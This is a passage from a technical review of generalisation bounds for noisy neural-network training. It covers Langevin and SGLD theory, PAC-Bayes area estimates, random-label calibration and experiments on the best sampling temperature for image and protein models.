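Suppose the labels are coin flips unrelated to the inputs, so every predictor has a population error of 1/2. Training starts with equal probability at "always answer 0" or "always answer 1". It stays at "always answer 1" if it starts there. Otherwise, it moves to a lookup table of the training labels at step one, and to "always answer 1" at step two.

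The predictors ignore the data at the start and from step two onwards, so the average gap is close to zero. After step one, the predictor in half of the runs is the lookup table, which makes no training errors. The average gap is then about 1/4, and more data doesn't reduce it.

The stationary distribution puts all its probability on "always answer 1". Its KL divergence from the initial distribution is only ln 2, which is why the final predictor generalises. But the divergence in the other direction, KL(q‖g), is infinite, because the stationary distribution gives no probability to "always answer 0". The second law bounds later divergences from the stationary distribution by this initial value, so here it doesn't restrict where the process goes next. In the Langevin diffusion, KL(q‖g) is at most βE_q[L], so it is finite whenever the average initial loss is finite.

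The same process shows that the start and the end need a common reference. Both distributions are independent of the data, so each has zero divergence from the reference if it serves as its own. Using these separate references guarantees a small gap at the start and the end, but not at step one.

### The experiments

Harel and colleagues trained networks with SGLD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They split the classes of each dataset into two equal groups to make the task binary. They used a fully connected network with four hidden layers for the first two datasets and a convolutional network for SVHN. The bounds below on the gap hold with 99% confidence.

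| β/n | MNIST: training error | Test error | Bound | Fashion-MNIST: training error | Test error | Bound | SVHN: training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.059 |
| 0.03 | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.067 | 0.102 |
| 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.234 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.228 |
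| 0.4 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.381 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.427 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.372 |
| 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.504 | 0.057 | 0.069 | 0.565 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.493 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.603 | 0.053 | 0.068 | 0.675 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.589 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.043 | 0.067 | 0.954 | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.833 |
| No noise | 0.000 | 0.023 | >1 | 0.025 | 0.068 | >1 | – | – | – |

Adding the training error to the bound gives a guaranteed limit on the population error. This limit is below 0.5 on all three datasets for β up to 0.4n. The sharper kl inequality extends the range slightly. On MNIST at β = 0.7n, it gives a limit of about 0.45, whereas the simple sum gives 0.52.

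The bounds are mostly very loose. On MNIST at β = n, the bound is about 50 times the measured gap of 0.012. The bound is also a poor guide to the best temperature. On MNIST it is lowest, at 0.21, at the highest temperature tested, where the test error was five times as large as without noise.

For SVHN at β = 0.01n, the bound is unusually close to the measured gap, at only twice its size, but the gap did not follow the bound as the temperature changed. It was 0.029 at both the highest and lowest temperatures and smaller in between. The listed values imply a training set of more than half a million images, so it probably included SVHN's large supplementary set of easier examples. If so, part of the gap comes from a difference between the training and test images, which bounds of this kind don't cover because they assume that both sets come from the same distribution.

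In the fourth task, which was synthetic, each input was a string of 70 bits and the label was the parity of three randomly chosen bits. Runs with β of at least n² overfitted, while those with β between about 1.5n and 12n generalised better. Harel and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds in several parity runs. But with an initial loss of 0.69, the simple formula gives 0.72 at β = 1.5n and more at lower temperatures, so it can't explain the good results across that range.

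Strictly, none of these experiments tests the theorem. The bounds apply to the continuous diffusion with a twice-differentiable loss, while the experiments measured errors from SGLD with finite steps, minibatches and ReLU units. The experiments do show that networks can learn at temperatures where the bound is informative.

### How much the assumptions matter

**Matched weight decay.** If training starts from a distribution p₀ other than q, the bound has an extra term, KL(p₀‖q), added to βE_q[L] inside the square root. For Gaussians, each weight contributes ½(r − 1 − ln r), where r is its initial variance divided by the variance that weight decay would preserve. With a million weights, a 1% mismatch adds only about 25. If the preserved variance is twice the initial one, the mismatch adds about 97,000, which makes the bound vacuous for 60,000 examples. If only one layer is mismatched, only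 that layer's weights contribute. Starting from a single fixed weight vector makes the term infinite.

Matched weight decay is typically too weak to explain the small gap on its own. Harel and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with similarly restricted weights can still fit any labels on k suitable points, using a number of weights proportional to k. Their construction first fits the labels with tiny outputs. Eight more layers of √k units each then multiply the output by k^(1/4) per layer, or k² in total. The restricted network therefore still has enough capacity to memorise, and it is the noise that limits memorisation during training.

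The general theorem covers any time-invariant Markov process with a stationary distribution proportional to q exp(−Ψ), where the potential Ψ is never negative. The average of Ψ at initialisation then replaces βE_q[L]. The process doesn't have to converge to this distribution, and if there are several, any will do, but at least one must exist. Without weight decay or a box, a sufficiently flexible network may eventually fit random labels, so no useful bound could hold for all time. The theorem also doesn't cover cooling schedules, because they make the process change with time.

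The general theorem doesn't require **equal noise in all directions**, but the explicit formula for Ψ does. One exception is noise in a box with variance proportional to L + α, for a constant α > 0. The potential is then (β + 1) ln(1 + L/α). With α = 0.01 and an initial loss of 0.69, the average potential is at most about 4.25(β + 1). Ordinary Langevin noise as weak as this noise is at zero loss would need an inverse temperature of 100β, which would make the corresponding term 69β. Noise that fades as the loss falls can therefore have a much better guarantee than noise that is weak everywhere. For general noise that varies with direction and position, the stationary distribution is rarely known. If the noise is missing in some directions, the weights may concentrate on a thin surface, which makes the divergence from q infinite.

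The theorem applies to continuous time. With a constant step size, the discretised update obeys the second law relative to its own stationary distribution, but the potential of that distribution is usually unknown. Bounding its difference from the Gibbs distribution tends to reintroduce the dependence on the number of weights and the smoothness of the loss that the theorem had removed. MALA avoids this problem but requires an accept-reject test.

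### A small gap is not a small test error

At β = 0 the average gap is zero, but a binary classifier is then no better than guessing. Raising the temperature lowers the bound on the gap, but it can do so by increasing the training error.

If binary labels are random, the population error is 1/2 whatever the network does, so a bound of 0.19 on the gap means the average training error is at least 0.31. With n = 10,000 and β = n/10, noisy training therefore can't fit random labels well on average, however long it runs. Harel and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because a high training error then shows that the network has not learned anything that carries over to new data.

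When the labels can be learned, the effect of noise on the test error depends on the task. On MNIST, the test error rose from 0.023 without noise to 0.028 at β = n. On Fashion-MNIST, it was about the same in both cases, but the training error was twice as high with noise. The gap therefore shrank only because the training error rose.

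## Can a bound say anything at low temperature, where networks can fit random labels?

A bound that depends only on β and n has the same value for every training set of n examples, including one whose labels are coin flips. If a network at some β fits 90% of the coin flips, its population error is 1/2 and its generalisation gap is 0.4. Any such bound must therefore be at least 0.4 at that β, even for a dataset on which the real gap is tiny. Once the network fits all the random labels, the bound is at least 0.5, which is vacuous. (The bound of Harel and colleagues also contains the initial loss, but this hardly depends on the labels.)

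Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, pointed out this obstacle and tested it by running SGLD on MNIST with true and random labels. In these runs, an earlier bound by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor, which holds for all data distributions, became vacuous well before the error on the true labels reached its minimum. Dziugaite and Roy's own bound lets the reference distribution depend on the data, as long as no single example influences it much. On true labels, it kept following the training error at lower temperatures.

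### What the random-label experiments established

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the problem prominent in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on true labels and on random ones, with the same training settings. On CIFAR-10, an Inception network with 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. Without weight decay or data augmentation, its test accuracy was 86% after training on true labels and 10%, the level of chance, after training on random ones. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a network learned 95% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

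In the experiments, networks trained on random labels had almost no training error. This rules out the explanation that networks generalise well because training only ever reaches simple functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, the generalisation gap would then be small for any labels, so random labels would produce a high training error.

Zhang and his co-authors drew the same conclusion about uniform stability. It is a property of the algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the two training runs. The stability bound β/(2n) for the Gibbs distribution has this weakness too, so a useful bound at low temperature has to depend on the labels.

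### Counting the weights that fit

Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, proves such a bound for a single weight vector w drawn from the Gibbs distribution g. It starts from a version of PAC-Bayes for single draws. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the draw,

kl(training error of w ‖ population error of w) ≤ (ln(g(w)/q(w)) + ln(2√n/δ))/n,

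where q is the reference distribution and kl is again the divergence between two biased coins. The formula requires at least eight examples.

The log-ratio equals −βL(w) − ln Z, so an upper limit on it requires a lower limit on the partition function Z. Let vol(a) be the probability, under q, of weights with a training loss of at most a. For any number r, the weights with loss at most L(w) + r contribute at least exp(−β(L(w) + r)) × vol(L(w) + r) to Z. Therefore

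ln(g(w)/q(w)) ≤ βr + ln(1/vol(L(w) + r)).

A larger r includes more weights in the volume but increases the first term, and the best bound uses the r that minimises the sum.

The volume includes every weight vector with similar or lower loss, not just those in the same basin as w, because g spreads its probability over all of them. The more of them there are, the less probability each one gets, and the less information a single draw gives about the training set.

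If the loss lies between 0 and 1, setting r = 1 makes the volume equal to 1 and leaves β, which recovers the familiar bounds of order β/n. At low temperature the bound can be much smaller. If a region of positive volume attains the lowest training loss, the log-ratio is at most ln(1/vol(L_min)) for every β. This happens, for example, when the loss counts mistakes and some weights classify every training example correctly with a margin, because small changes to those weights then cause no mistakes.

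With a smooth loss, there may be no such region. By singular learning theory, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum then have volume proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. For weights at the minimum, the best r is λ/β, and the limit on the log-ratio grows like λ ln β. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) uses this theory to derive explicit bounds for ReLU networks and low-rank matrix completion.

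When the labels are random, the weights that fit them perfectly have a tiny volume, 2⁻ⁿ on average over the labels, because any fixed classifier matches n coin flips with probability 2⁻ⁿ. So ln(1/vol) is about n ln 2 or more, and the bound on the population error is at least about 1/2, which is consistent with the true error of 1/2 on random labels. Maurer proves a related result for general data: weights whose training loss is well below the lowest possible population loss have a small total volume, even if training can find them.

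The bound can be small even if the weights that fit the true labels occupy a tiny volume. Maurer considers 10,000 MNIST examples, β = 100,000 and a test error of about 0.01. With r = 0.001, βr is 100, and a volume of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, contributes another 100. Each adds about 0.01 to the bound. But nobody could measure so small a volume by drawing weights from q and counting how many fit, so Maurer concludes that the bound seems impossible to compute.

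### The log-density as an area

Maurer and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the training loss at a series of temperatures. The derivative of −ln Z with respect to β is the mean training loss, and −ln Z is zero at β = 0. Write ℓ(b) for the mean training loss of the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature b. Integrating gives

−ln Z = ∫₀^β ℓ(b) db,

and subtracting βL(w) gives

ln(g(w)/q(w)) = ∫₀^β (ℓ(b) − L(w)) db.

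The right-hand side is the area between the curve of mean training loss and a horizontal line at the loss of w. Averaging over w gives KL(g‖q), the area between the curve and a line at the final mean loss ℓ(β). This result is exact, unlike the volume argument. In the toy model with four weight settings, the area under the curve up to β = 10 is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Subtracting 10 × 0.0520 for the final loss leaves 0.173, which matches the KL divergence calculated directly.

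The formula has long been known in statistical mechanics. Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) used the same integral to estimate a KL divergence for a PAC-Bayes bound in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. Maurer and colleagues discovered this earlier work only after submitting their own paper.

If w makes no training errors and the area is A, a simplified form of the bound is

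population error ≤ 2(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

With n = 8,000, A = 400 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 8.2, so the bound is 2 × 408.2/8,000, or about 0.10. Solving the kl inequality exactly gives 1 − exp(−408.2/8,000), or about 0.05, so the simplification roughly doubles the bound.

An area of 400 is possible only if the loss falls early. For instance, the mean loss could start at 0.5, fall in a straight line to 0.1 at β = 1,000, and reach practically zero at β = 3,000. With random labels, the population error is 1/2, and the same calculation gives a lower limit on the area. Except with probability 0.05, a draw can have zero training error only if the area is at least about 5,500. If the mean loss starts at 0.5 and never rises, the area can reach 5,500 only when β is at least 11,000.

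Two datasets can therefore both have zero training error at low temperature but very different bounds, because their curves differ at higher temperatures. Maurer and colleagues say that small training errors at high temperature already indicate good generalisation at low temperature. But the low-temperature end of the curve can also matter. Near a quadratic minimum with 1,000 well-curved directions, cooling by a factor of ten adds about 1,150 to the area, nearly three times the total in the example.

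### Before convergence and with imperfect samples

The limit on KL(pₜ‖q) given earlier starts at βE_q[L] and shrinks towards the area under the curve as training converges. With n = 8,000, β = 64,000, an initial loss of 0.5 and an area of 400, the limit starts at 32,000 and shrinks towards 400. In this example, at zero training error, the generalisation bound falls below 1/2 only after KL(pₜ‖g) has dropped to about 16% of its initial value.

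The single-run version again uses the largest log-ratio, for which Maurer and colleagues know of no useful convergence guarantee.

To compute the area, one chooses a grid of inverse temperatures from 0 to β, runs a sampler at each, and adds up the mean losses multiplied by the widths of the intervals. Using the loss at the left end of each interval gives an overestimate, because the true curve never rises. But practical samplers only approximate the Gibbs distributions. If their mean losses are never below the true ones, the estimated area remains an overestimate and needs no correction. Otherwise, for a loss between 0 and 1, the area needs a correction of at most

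Σ (interval width) × √(KL(sampled distribution‖Gibbs distribution)/2).

The bound on the average error also needs the KL divergence between the sampled and Gibbs distributions at the final β. Both terms vanish as sampling improves, so the bound is stable in principle, but in practice the sampling must be very accurate. At β = 64,000, keeping the correction to the area below 100 would require KL divergences of about 0.000005 if they were equal across the grid. For a single draw, the divergence at the final temperature may have to be exponentially small in n.

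For unbounded losses whose slope is at most m, the paper mistakenly states a correction proportional to the KL divergence, assuming a log-Sobolev inequality with constant α. The proof uses Otto and Villani's inequality, which bounds the *square* of the Wasserstein distance, so each term should contain m√(2KL/α). The correction still goes to zero, but more slowly than the paper states.

### Calibrating the area against random labels

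None of the bounds that Maurer and colleagues report for real networks comes with these guarantees. For their smallest network, which has 392,500 weights, the convergence theorem of Vempala and Wibisono would need a step size of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to distinguish the Gibbs distribution at β from the one at 2β, even with the log-Sobolev constant and the curvature limit both optimistically set to 1. The experiments used step sizes of 0.01 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10 with SGLD, which are more than 10,000 times larger. Each run ended when a slow running average of the loss stopped falling, which doesn't prove convergence.

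They therefore rescale the estimated areas by training on the same images with random labels. Let A be the estimated area for the true labels and A′ the one for the random labels. The calibration assumes that

KL(true labels)/KL(random labels) = A/A′,

where each KL divergence is between the distribution that SGLD actually produces and the reference. The idea is that sampling errors should distort both areas similarly, since the images and the network are the same. In binary classification, the population error on random labels is known to be 1/2. The calibration factor is the smallest number r for which the bound, with rA′ in place of the divergence, is at least 1/2 for the random labels at every temperature tested. The bound for the true labels then uses rA. No test data are necessary.

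This reasoning has a gap. It needs rA′ to be at least as large as the real divergence for random labels, but at the temperature that determines r, PAC-Bayes implies only that the real divergence is at least rA′ (with high probability). The two match if the PAC-Bayes bound is tight for random labels. If it is loose, rA may be smaller than the divergence for the true labels, and the result may not be a valid upper bound.

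Maurer and colleagues sketch a partial justification of the ratio assumption for Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian reference. As β grows, the label-dependent part of the divergence stays constant while the rest grows like ln β, and the same is true of the area. Both ratios therefore converge to 1. Near this limit, true and random labels have almost the same divergence, so the method can't be used to distinguish them. The image experiments rely on the areas being very different, so the argument gives them little support.

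The calibration factor was stable across ten random seeds for the main networks, at 0.75 ± 0.02 on MNIST and 0.84 ± 0.02 on CIFAR-10. It varied much more between architectures, from 0.89 down to 0.08. It was below 1 in every reported case, so calibration made the bounds smaller. This reduction could be legitimate if the samplers overestimate the losses, as the discretised Langevin algorithm does in the linear model.

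### The experiments with 8,000 examples

Maurer and colleagues trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST and animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They trained each network with SGLD on 8,000 examples, using a bounded loss, at β = 0, 500, 1,000 and each doubling up to 64,000. The bounds below are calibrated.

| Data and network | Calibration factor | Bound at β = 1,000 | Bound at β = 64,000 | Test error at β = 64,000 |
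|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 0.177 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.055 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 0.291 | 0.227 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.178 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.18 | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.090 |

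With random labels, the two-layer networks had a training error of about 0.1 or less at β = 64,000, so any bound that depends only on β and n would be at least about 0.4 at that β. The calibrated bounds for true labels are far lower and fall as β rises from 1,000 to 64,000. With true labels, the training error on MNIST dropped from 0.5 to 0.17 by β = 500 and to 0.1 by β = 1,000. It dropped more slowly on CIFAR-10, where the bounds and test errors are higher.

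For true labels, the bounds stayed above the measured test errors in all the experiments, including those on SVHN and with full gradients. This is evidence for the method. The calibration forces the bounds for random labels to be at least 1/2, so they are not an independent test. On each dataset, the bounds at β = 1,000 also rank the networks in the same order as the test errors at β = 64,000, although three networks per dataset is a small sample.

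The calibration matters most for LeNet-5. If its training error was zero, the same area without calibration would give a bound of about 0.37 instead of 0.038. For the two-layer MNIST network, the bound would rise only from 0.086 to about 0.11.

### Comparison on the full MNIST dataset

Maurer and colleagues also trained on all of MNIST with ten classes and compared their bounds with those in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020). The earlier method learns a Gaussian distribution over the weights by directly minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. Its reference distribution is centred either on random initial weights or on weights trained on half of the data. In the second case, the bound uses only the other half, so the reference is still independent of the data in the bound.

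| Network | Method | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, random reference | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| Fully connected | Maurer and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.247 |
| Fully connected | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, trained reference | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Convolutional | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, random reference | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| Convolutional | Maurer and colleagues | 0.018 | 0.203 |
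| Convolutional | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, trained reference | 0.010 | 0.016 |

For each network, the table shows the earlier method's lowest bound with each kind of reference. Maurer and colleagues compare their results only with those for the random reference, and their bounds and test errors are both lower. The trained reference gives bounds about ten times smaller than theirs. They are also rigorous, with 96.5% confidence that includes the uncertainty from estimating the training error with 150,000 weight samples, whereas the calibrated bounds rest on an unproven assumption. But the area method applies to ordinary noisy training, without a special objective.

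Ujváry and colleagues estimated the area without calibrating it against random labels. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampler with an accept-reject step, on small networks at β = n. One of their estimates gave a bound of 0.176 for ten-class MNIST, where the test error was 0.069, and a bound of 0.108 for separating odd digits from even ones, where the test error was 0.042. They ran four chains of 5,000 samples at each temperature, and standard diagnostics indicated approximate convergence. However, they acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the assumptions behind such estimates.

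## Which temperature lets a network both fit its data and generalise?

Raising β usually lowers the training loss but loosens the known bounds on the generalisation gap. Whether any β gives both a low loss and a small gap depends on the labels. No β achieves both when the labels are coin flips. In simple linear regression, a wide range of β does. For neural networks, the evidence comes mainly from experiments.

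### Why β must be of order n for arbitrary labels

Tsipory and colleagues prove that noisy training reaches a low loss on any bounded labels, but only if β is at least of order n. They argue that a better proof could not remove this condition:

1. The gap bound of Harel and colleagues holds throughout training and for every source of data, including one that labels its examples by coin flips.
2. If the initial loss stays fixed and β grows more slowly than n, this bound tends to zero as n grows.
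3. Suppose someone proved that training at such a β reaches a low loss on arbitrary bounded labels. The proof would cover coin flips too.
4. The population loss on coin flips would then also be low. But nobody can predict a fresh coin flip, so no such proof is possible.

Step 4 needs some care, because the gap bound covers errors between 0 and 1, while the squared loss has no upper limit. Suppose the labels are −1 and 1, and clip the network's outputs to the same range. Half the squared error then lies between 0 and 2, so the bound on its gap doubles. On fresh coin flips its average is at least 1/2, which is also the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Clipping can't increase the training loss, so with probability at least 1 − δ the average training loss is at least

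1/2 − 2√((βE_q[L] + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With n = 100,000, β = 1,000, an initial loss of 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.36. The network can therefore do only a little better than always outputting zero, no matter how wide it is or how long it trains.

The conclusion is asymptotic, and convergence can be extremely slow. Tsipory and colleagues give β = n^0.99 as an example of β growing more slowly than n. With an initial loss of 1, the gap bound then falls below 0.1 only when n exceeds about 10¹⁷⁰. For real datasets, the ratio β/n matters more than how fast β grows with n.

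For networks with one hidden layer under the standard parameterisation, β of order n is also enough, so the requirement has the right order. The argument doesn't show whether deep networks need the β of order n² in the theorem.

They say one could get around the obstacle by assuming some structure in the labels or by adding a corrective term to the bound on the training loss. That term would have to be large when the labels are random.

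### Why structured labels are different

The bound on the generalisation gap uses the fact that the KL divergence of the weights from the reference is at most β times the fall in average loss. Fitting n coin-flip labels without error requires a divergence of at least about n ln 2, or 69,000 for 100,000 examples. If the labels follow a simple rule, a much smaller divergence, and therefore a much smaller β, may be enough.

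Harel and colleagues work through a case where everything can be calculated. Each input x has d entries, which are independent standard Gaussians, and its label y is x·w\* plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², where w\* is a fixed vector of length 1. The model is linear, the loss is half the mean squared error, and there are more examples than weights. The reference distribution has variance 1/d per weight, as in standard initialisation.

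Because the loss is quadratic, the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian. If d is much smaller than both β and n, its average losses are approximately

training loss = (σ²/2)(1 − d/n) + d/(2β),

population loss = (σ²/2)(1 + d/n) + d/(2β).

The term σ²/2 comes from the label noise, which no model can predict. The terms with d/n describe ordinary overfitting, in which the weights adapt to the label noise in the training set. The injected noise adds d/(2β) to both losses, which is the loss floor for any quadratic loss.

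Take d = 100, n = 100,000, β = 3,000 and σ² = 0.1. The initial loss is then 1.05, and the results are:

| | No injected noise | β = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.0500 | 0.0666 |
| Population loss | 0.0501 | 0.0667 |

The injected noise adds 0.017 to the training loss, and the bound on the generalisation gap is about 0.12. The bound applies to an error between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of predictions that miss by more than a chosen tolerance, and not to the squared loss. We can make both numbers as small as we like if β is much larger than d and much smaller than n. Harel and colleagues point out that earlier theory for the Gibbs distribution used β of order √n. Here √n is 316, and by the same formula the injected noise at that β would add about 0.16, roughly ten times as much.

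Whether an added loss of 0.017 is small depends on the label noise. Harel and colleagues treat it as minor below σ²/2, which requires β above about d/σ², or 1,000 here. With nearly noiseless labels, the added loss at the same β would make up most of the final loss.

The Gibbs distribution in this example has a KL divergence of only about 170 from the reference, while β times the fall in average loss is nearly 3,000. Using the actual divergence lowers the PAC-Bayes bound from 0.12 to about 0.03. The true gap in squared loss is about 0.0001 with or without injected noise, so noise doesn't improve generalisation here. It raises the population loss from 0.050 to 0.067, and its only benefit is a guarantee that anyone could compute before training.

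The example also shows how much data the guarantee needs. To keep the cost of the noise below ε and the gap bound below g, β must be at least d/(2ε) and at most about 2ng²/E_q[L]. Such a β exists only if

n ≥ dE_q[L]/(4εg²).

If the initial loss is about 1, achieving a loss floor of 0.017 and a generalisation bound of 0.12 requires roughly 1,000 examples per weight, or a billion examples for a million weights. Harel and colleagues regard this as a mild restriction for linear regression, which needs more examples than weights anyway to reach a low population loss. Neural networks often have more weights than examples, so for them the calculation helps only if the loss is nearly flat in most directions, which makes the loss floor much smaller than d/(2β).

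### Sampling a network with a million weights

Calculations of this kind aren't available for realistic networks, so researchers have searched for the best temperature by sampling. *Controlled Langevin dynamics for sampling of feedforward neural networks trained with minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) uses a method designed to keep the temperature accurate despite minibatches.

Their method gives the weights momentum, so the gradient and the noise change each weight's velocity, and friction reduces it. The method periodically measures the variance of each component of the minibatch gradient and reduces the injected noise so that the two sources of noise together have the variance that the chosen temperature requires. It also gives each weight an artificial mass, which is larger where the minibatch noise is larger. With suitable masses, minibatch noise is only a small part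 of the total noise, and its correlations between weights hardly matter.

On a network of 11,160 weights, the method agreed with full-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to within about 2% on the average loss, training error and squared length of the weight vector. The loss differed slightly more at low temperatures, where runs can get stuck in local minima. For the largest network, with 1,006,110 weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was too slow to move appreciably from its starting point, so there is no exact result to compare with.

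The main task was to classify artificial data from ten classes, each with a random reference vector of 100 entries, all −1 or 1. Each example was a copy of its class's vector in which each entry was flipped with probability 0.355. About 10% of examples are closer to another class's vector than to their own, so even the best possible classifier has an error of about 0.1. The training set had about 5 million examples, or five per weight.

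Zambon and colleagues use the mean loss plus a fixed weight-decay penalty as the energy, so β is the inverse of their temperature. In the table, T = n/β is the temperature relative to the Bayesian posterior.

| Training | β | β/n | T | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 10 million | 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Best range | 1–5 million | 0.2–1 | 1–5 | about 0.113 |
| Adam with early stopping | – | – | – | 0.112 |

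Adam is a widely used variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Early stopping ends training when the error on separate validation data is lowest.

At the low temperature the training error was only 0.014, so the network had memorised many of the ambiguous examples. Raising the temperature past β ≈ n increased the average training loss sharply and reduced the test error. The jump in loss resembles the switch between a deep basin and a wide one in the earlier two-basin calculation.

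Sampling in the best temperature range only matched Adam's accuracy, but its test error stayed low. At β = 0.66n, the error fluctuated around the same value until the run ended. With Adam, and with sampling at β = 2n, the error reached a minimum and then rose as the network overfitted. Zambon and colleagues conclude that sampling at a suitable temperature needs no validation set for early stopping.

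Someone still has to choose the temperature. The paper states that the useful range covers several orders of magnitude, but the flat minimum it reports covers only a factor of five. It also reports that the variance of the minibatch gradients was lowest in the same temperature range as the test error. If this relation holds for other tasks, it could help identify the right temperature without validation data.

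The gap bound of Harel and colleagues doesn't explain these results. It requires the weight decay to match the initialisation, but here the weight-decay coefficient was fixed, so changing the temperature tempered the whole posterior, including the prior. With ten classes, the initial log loss is about 2.3, so even if the weight decay did match, the bound would be 0.48 at β = 0.2n and 0.87 at β = 0.66n.

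### Tests on images

On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Zambon and colleagues used a single value, β = 2 million, which is about 33n or T = 0.03. They compared their method with a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight:

| Network | Zambon and colleagues' method | Adaptive SGLD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0189 | 0.0246 | 0.0187 |
| Convolutional | 0.0082 | 0.0079 | 0.0062 |

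These are the lowest test errors reached during the runs, averaged over three starting points. Taking the lowest error means using the test data to choose the stopping time, so these results don't show that sampling removes the need for early stopping. On the convolutional network, the method's error was a third higher than Adam's, although the paper's abstract describes the method's generalisation on MNIST as optimal regardless of architecture.

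The preprint of *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes a test on Fashion-MNIST instead. They used random projection to reduce each image to 100 values of −1 or 1, so that the network could stay the same as in the artificial task. The test error stayed around 0.2 for all β between 2 million and 20 million, or about 33n to 330n. Adam reached its lowest error just as quickly but soon began to overfit.

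The useful values of β were therefore of similar size in the two tests, although one training set was about 80 times larger than the other. This suggests that the useful range depends more on the network than on the number of examples. But the tests also used different data and different strengths of weight decay, and neither varied the number of examples on its own.

Other image experiments also don't show that an intermediate temperature is best. Harel and colleagues' networks did best on MNIST without injected noise, and Maurer and colleagues' networks still generalised well at β = 8n.

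### Sampling models of protein sequences

Ghiringhelli, Zambon and Tiana (2026), in *Sampling at intermediate temperatures is optimal for training large language models*, applied the same method to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The networks were small, with at most 174,000 weights. The task was to fill in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in artificial sequences designed to fold into one particular structure. Each sequence had 86 positions, about 15% of them hidden. The study used 1,000 sequences for training, 1,000 for validation and 13,000 for testing.

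They compared transformers of one and four blocks with a similar network that replaced the attention mechanism with a simple average over the visible positions. Attention allows a transformer to weigh each position in a sequence differently when it predicts another. The table gives the fraction of hidden amino acids that each network predicted wrongly on the test set:

| Network | Weights | Best temperature | Adam, early stopping | Adam, trained much longer |
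|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-block transformer | 44,000 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Four-block transformer | 169,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Network without attention | 174,000 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Ghiringhelli and colleagues give temperatures only as multiples of T½, the temperature at which the average loss rises fastest. T½ differs between networks, so these temperatures can't be converted to β. The best temperatures were 1.3 T½ for the one-block transformer and 1.1 T½ for the other two networks. The loss rose abruptly near T½ in the network without attention but gradually in the transformers, which therefore predicted well over a wider range of temperatures.

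Sampling improves on early stopping most clearly in the network without attention. For the four-block transformer, the difference of 0.02 is about the same as the variation between Adam runs. For the one-block transformer reduced to 8,000 weights, sampling gave an error of 0.40 and early stopping 0.39. Sampling started from weights trained with Adam and kept the length of the weight vector fixed at the typical value for early-stopped networks, so the comparison is between early stopping alone and early stopping followed by sampling.

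Researchers often treat very long training with Adam as the zero-temperature limit. This approximation held for two of the networks, whose errors after long training were similar to those of low-temperature samples. But the four-block transformer generalised much better when trained with Adam than when sampled at low temperature, although both fitted the training set perfectly. Adam evidently reaches the various perfect fits with different probabilities from those in the Gibbs distribution.

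Sampling at the best temperature did better than early stopping for three of ten natural protein families, equally well for five and worse for two. The best temperature was far below T½ in three of the ten families.

The best temperature also depended on what the researchers measured. The attention weights can show which amino acids touch in the folded protein, even though the network isn't trained to find these contacts. For the one-block transformer, the contacts were clearest at temperatures above the one that gave the best sequence predictions.

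Ghiringhelli and colleagues suggest that large language models work well because their training stops at losses typical of intermediate temperatures. Their experiments are far too small to test this, and they say they can't yet tell how their results scale.

### The cold posterior effect

The sampling experiments above measured the average error of individual weight vectors. Bayesian methods instead draw many weight vectors and average their predictions. In theory, if the prior and the likelihood correctly describe how the data arise, averaging over the posterior at T = 1 gives the lowest expected log loss of any method.

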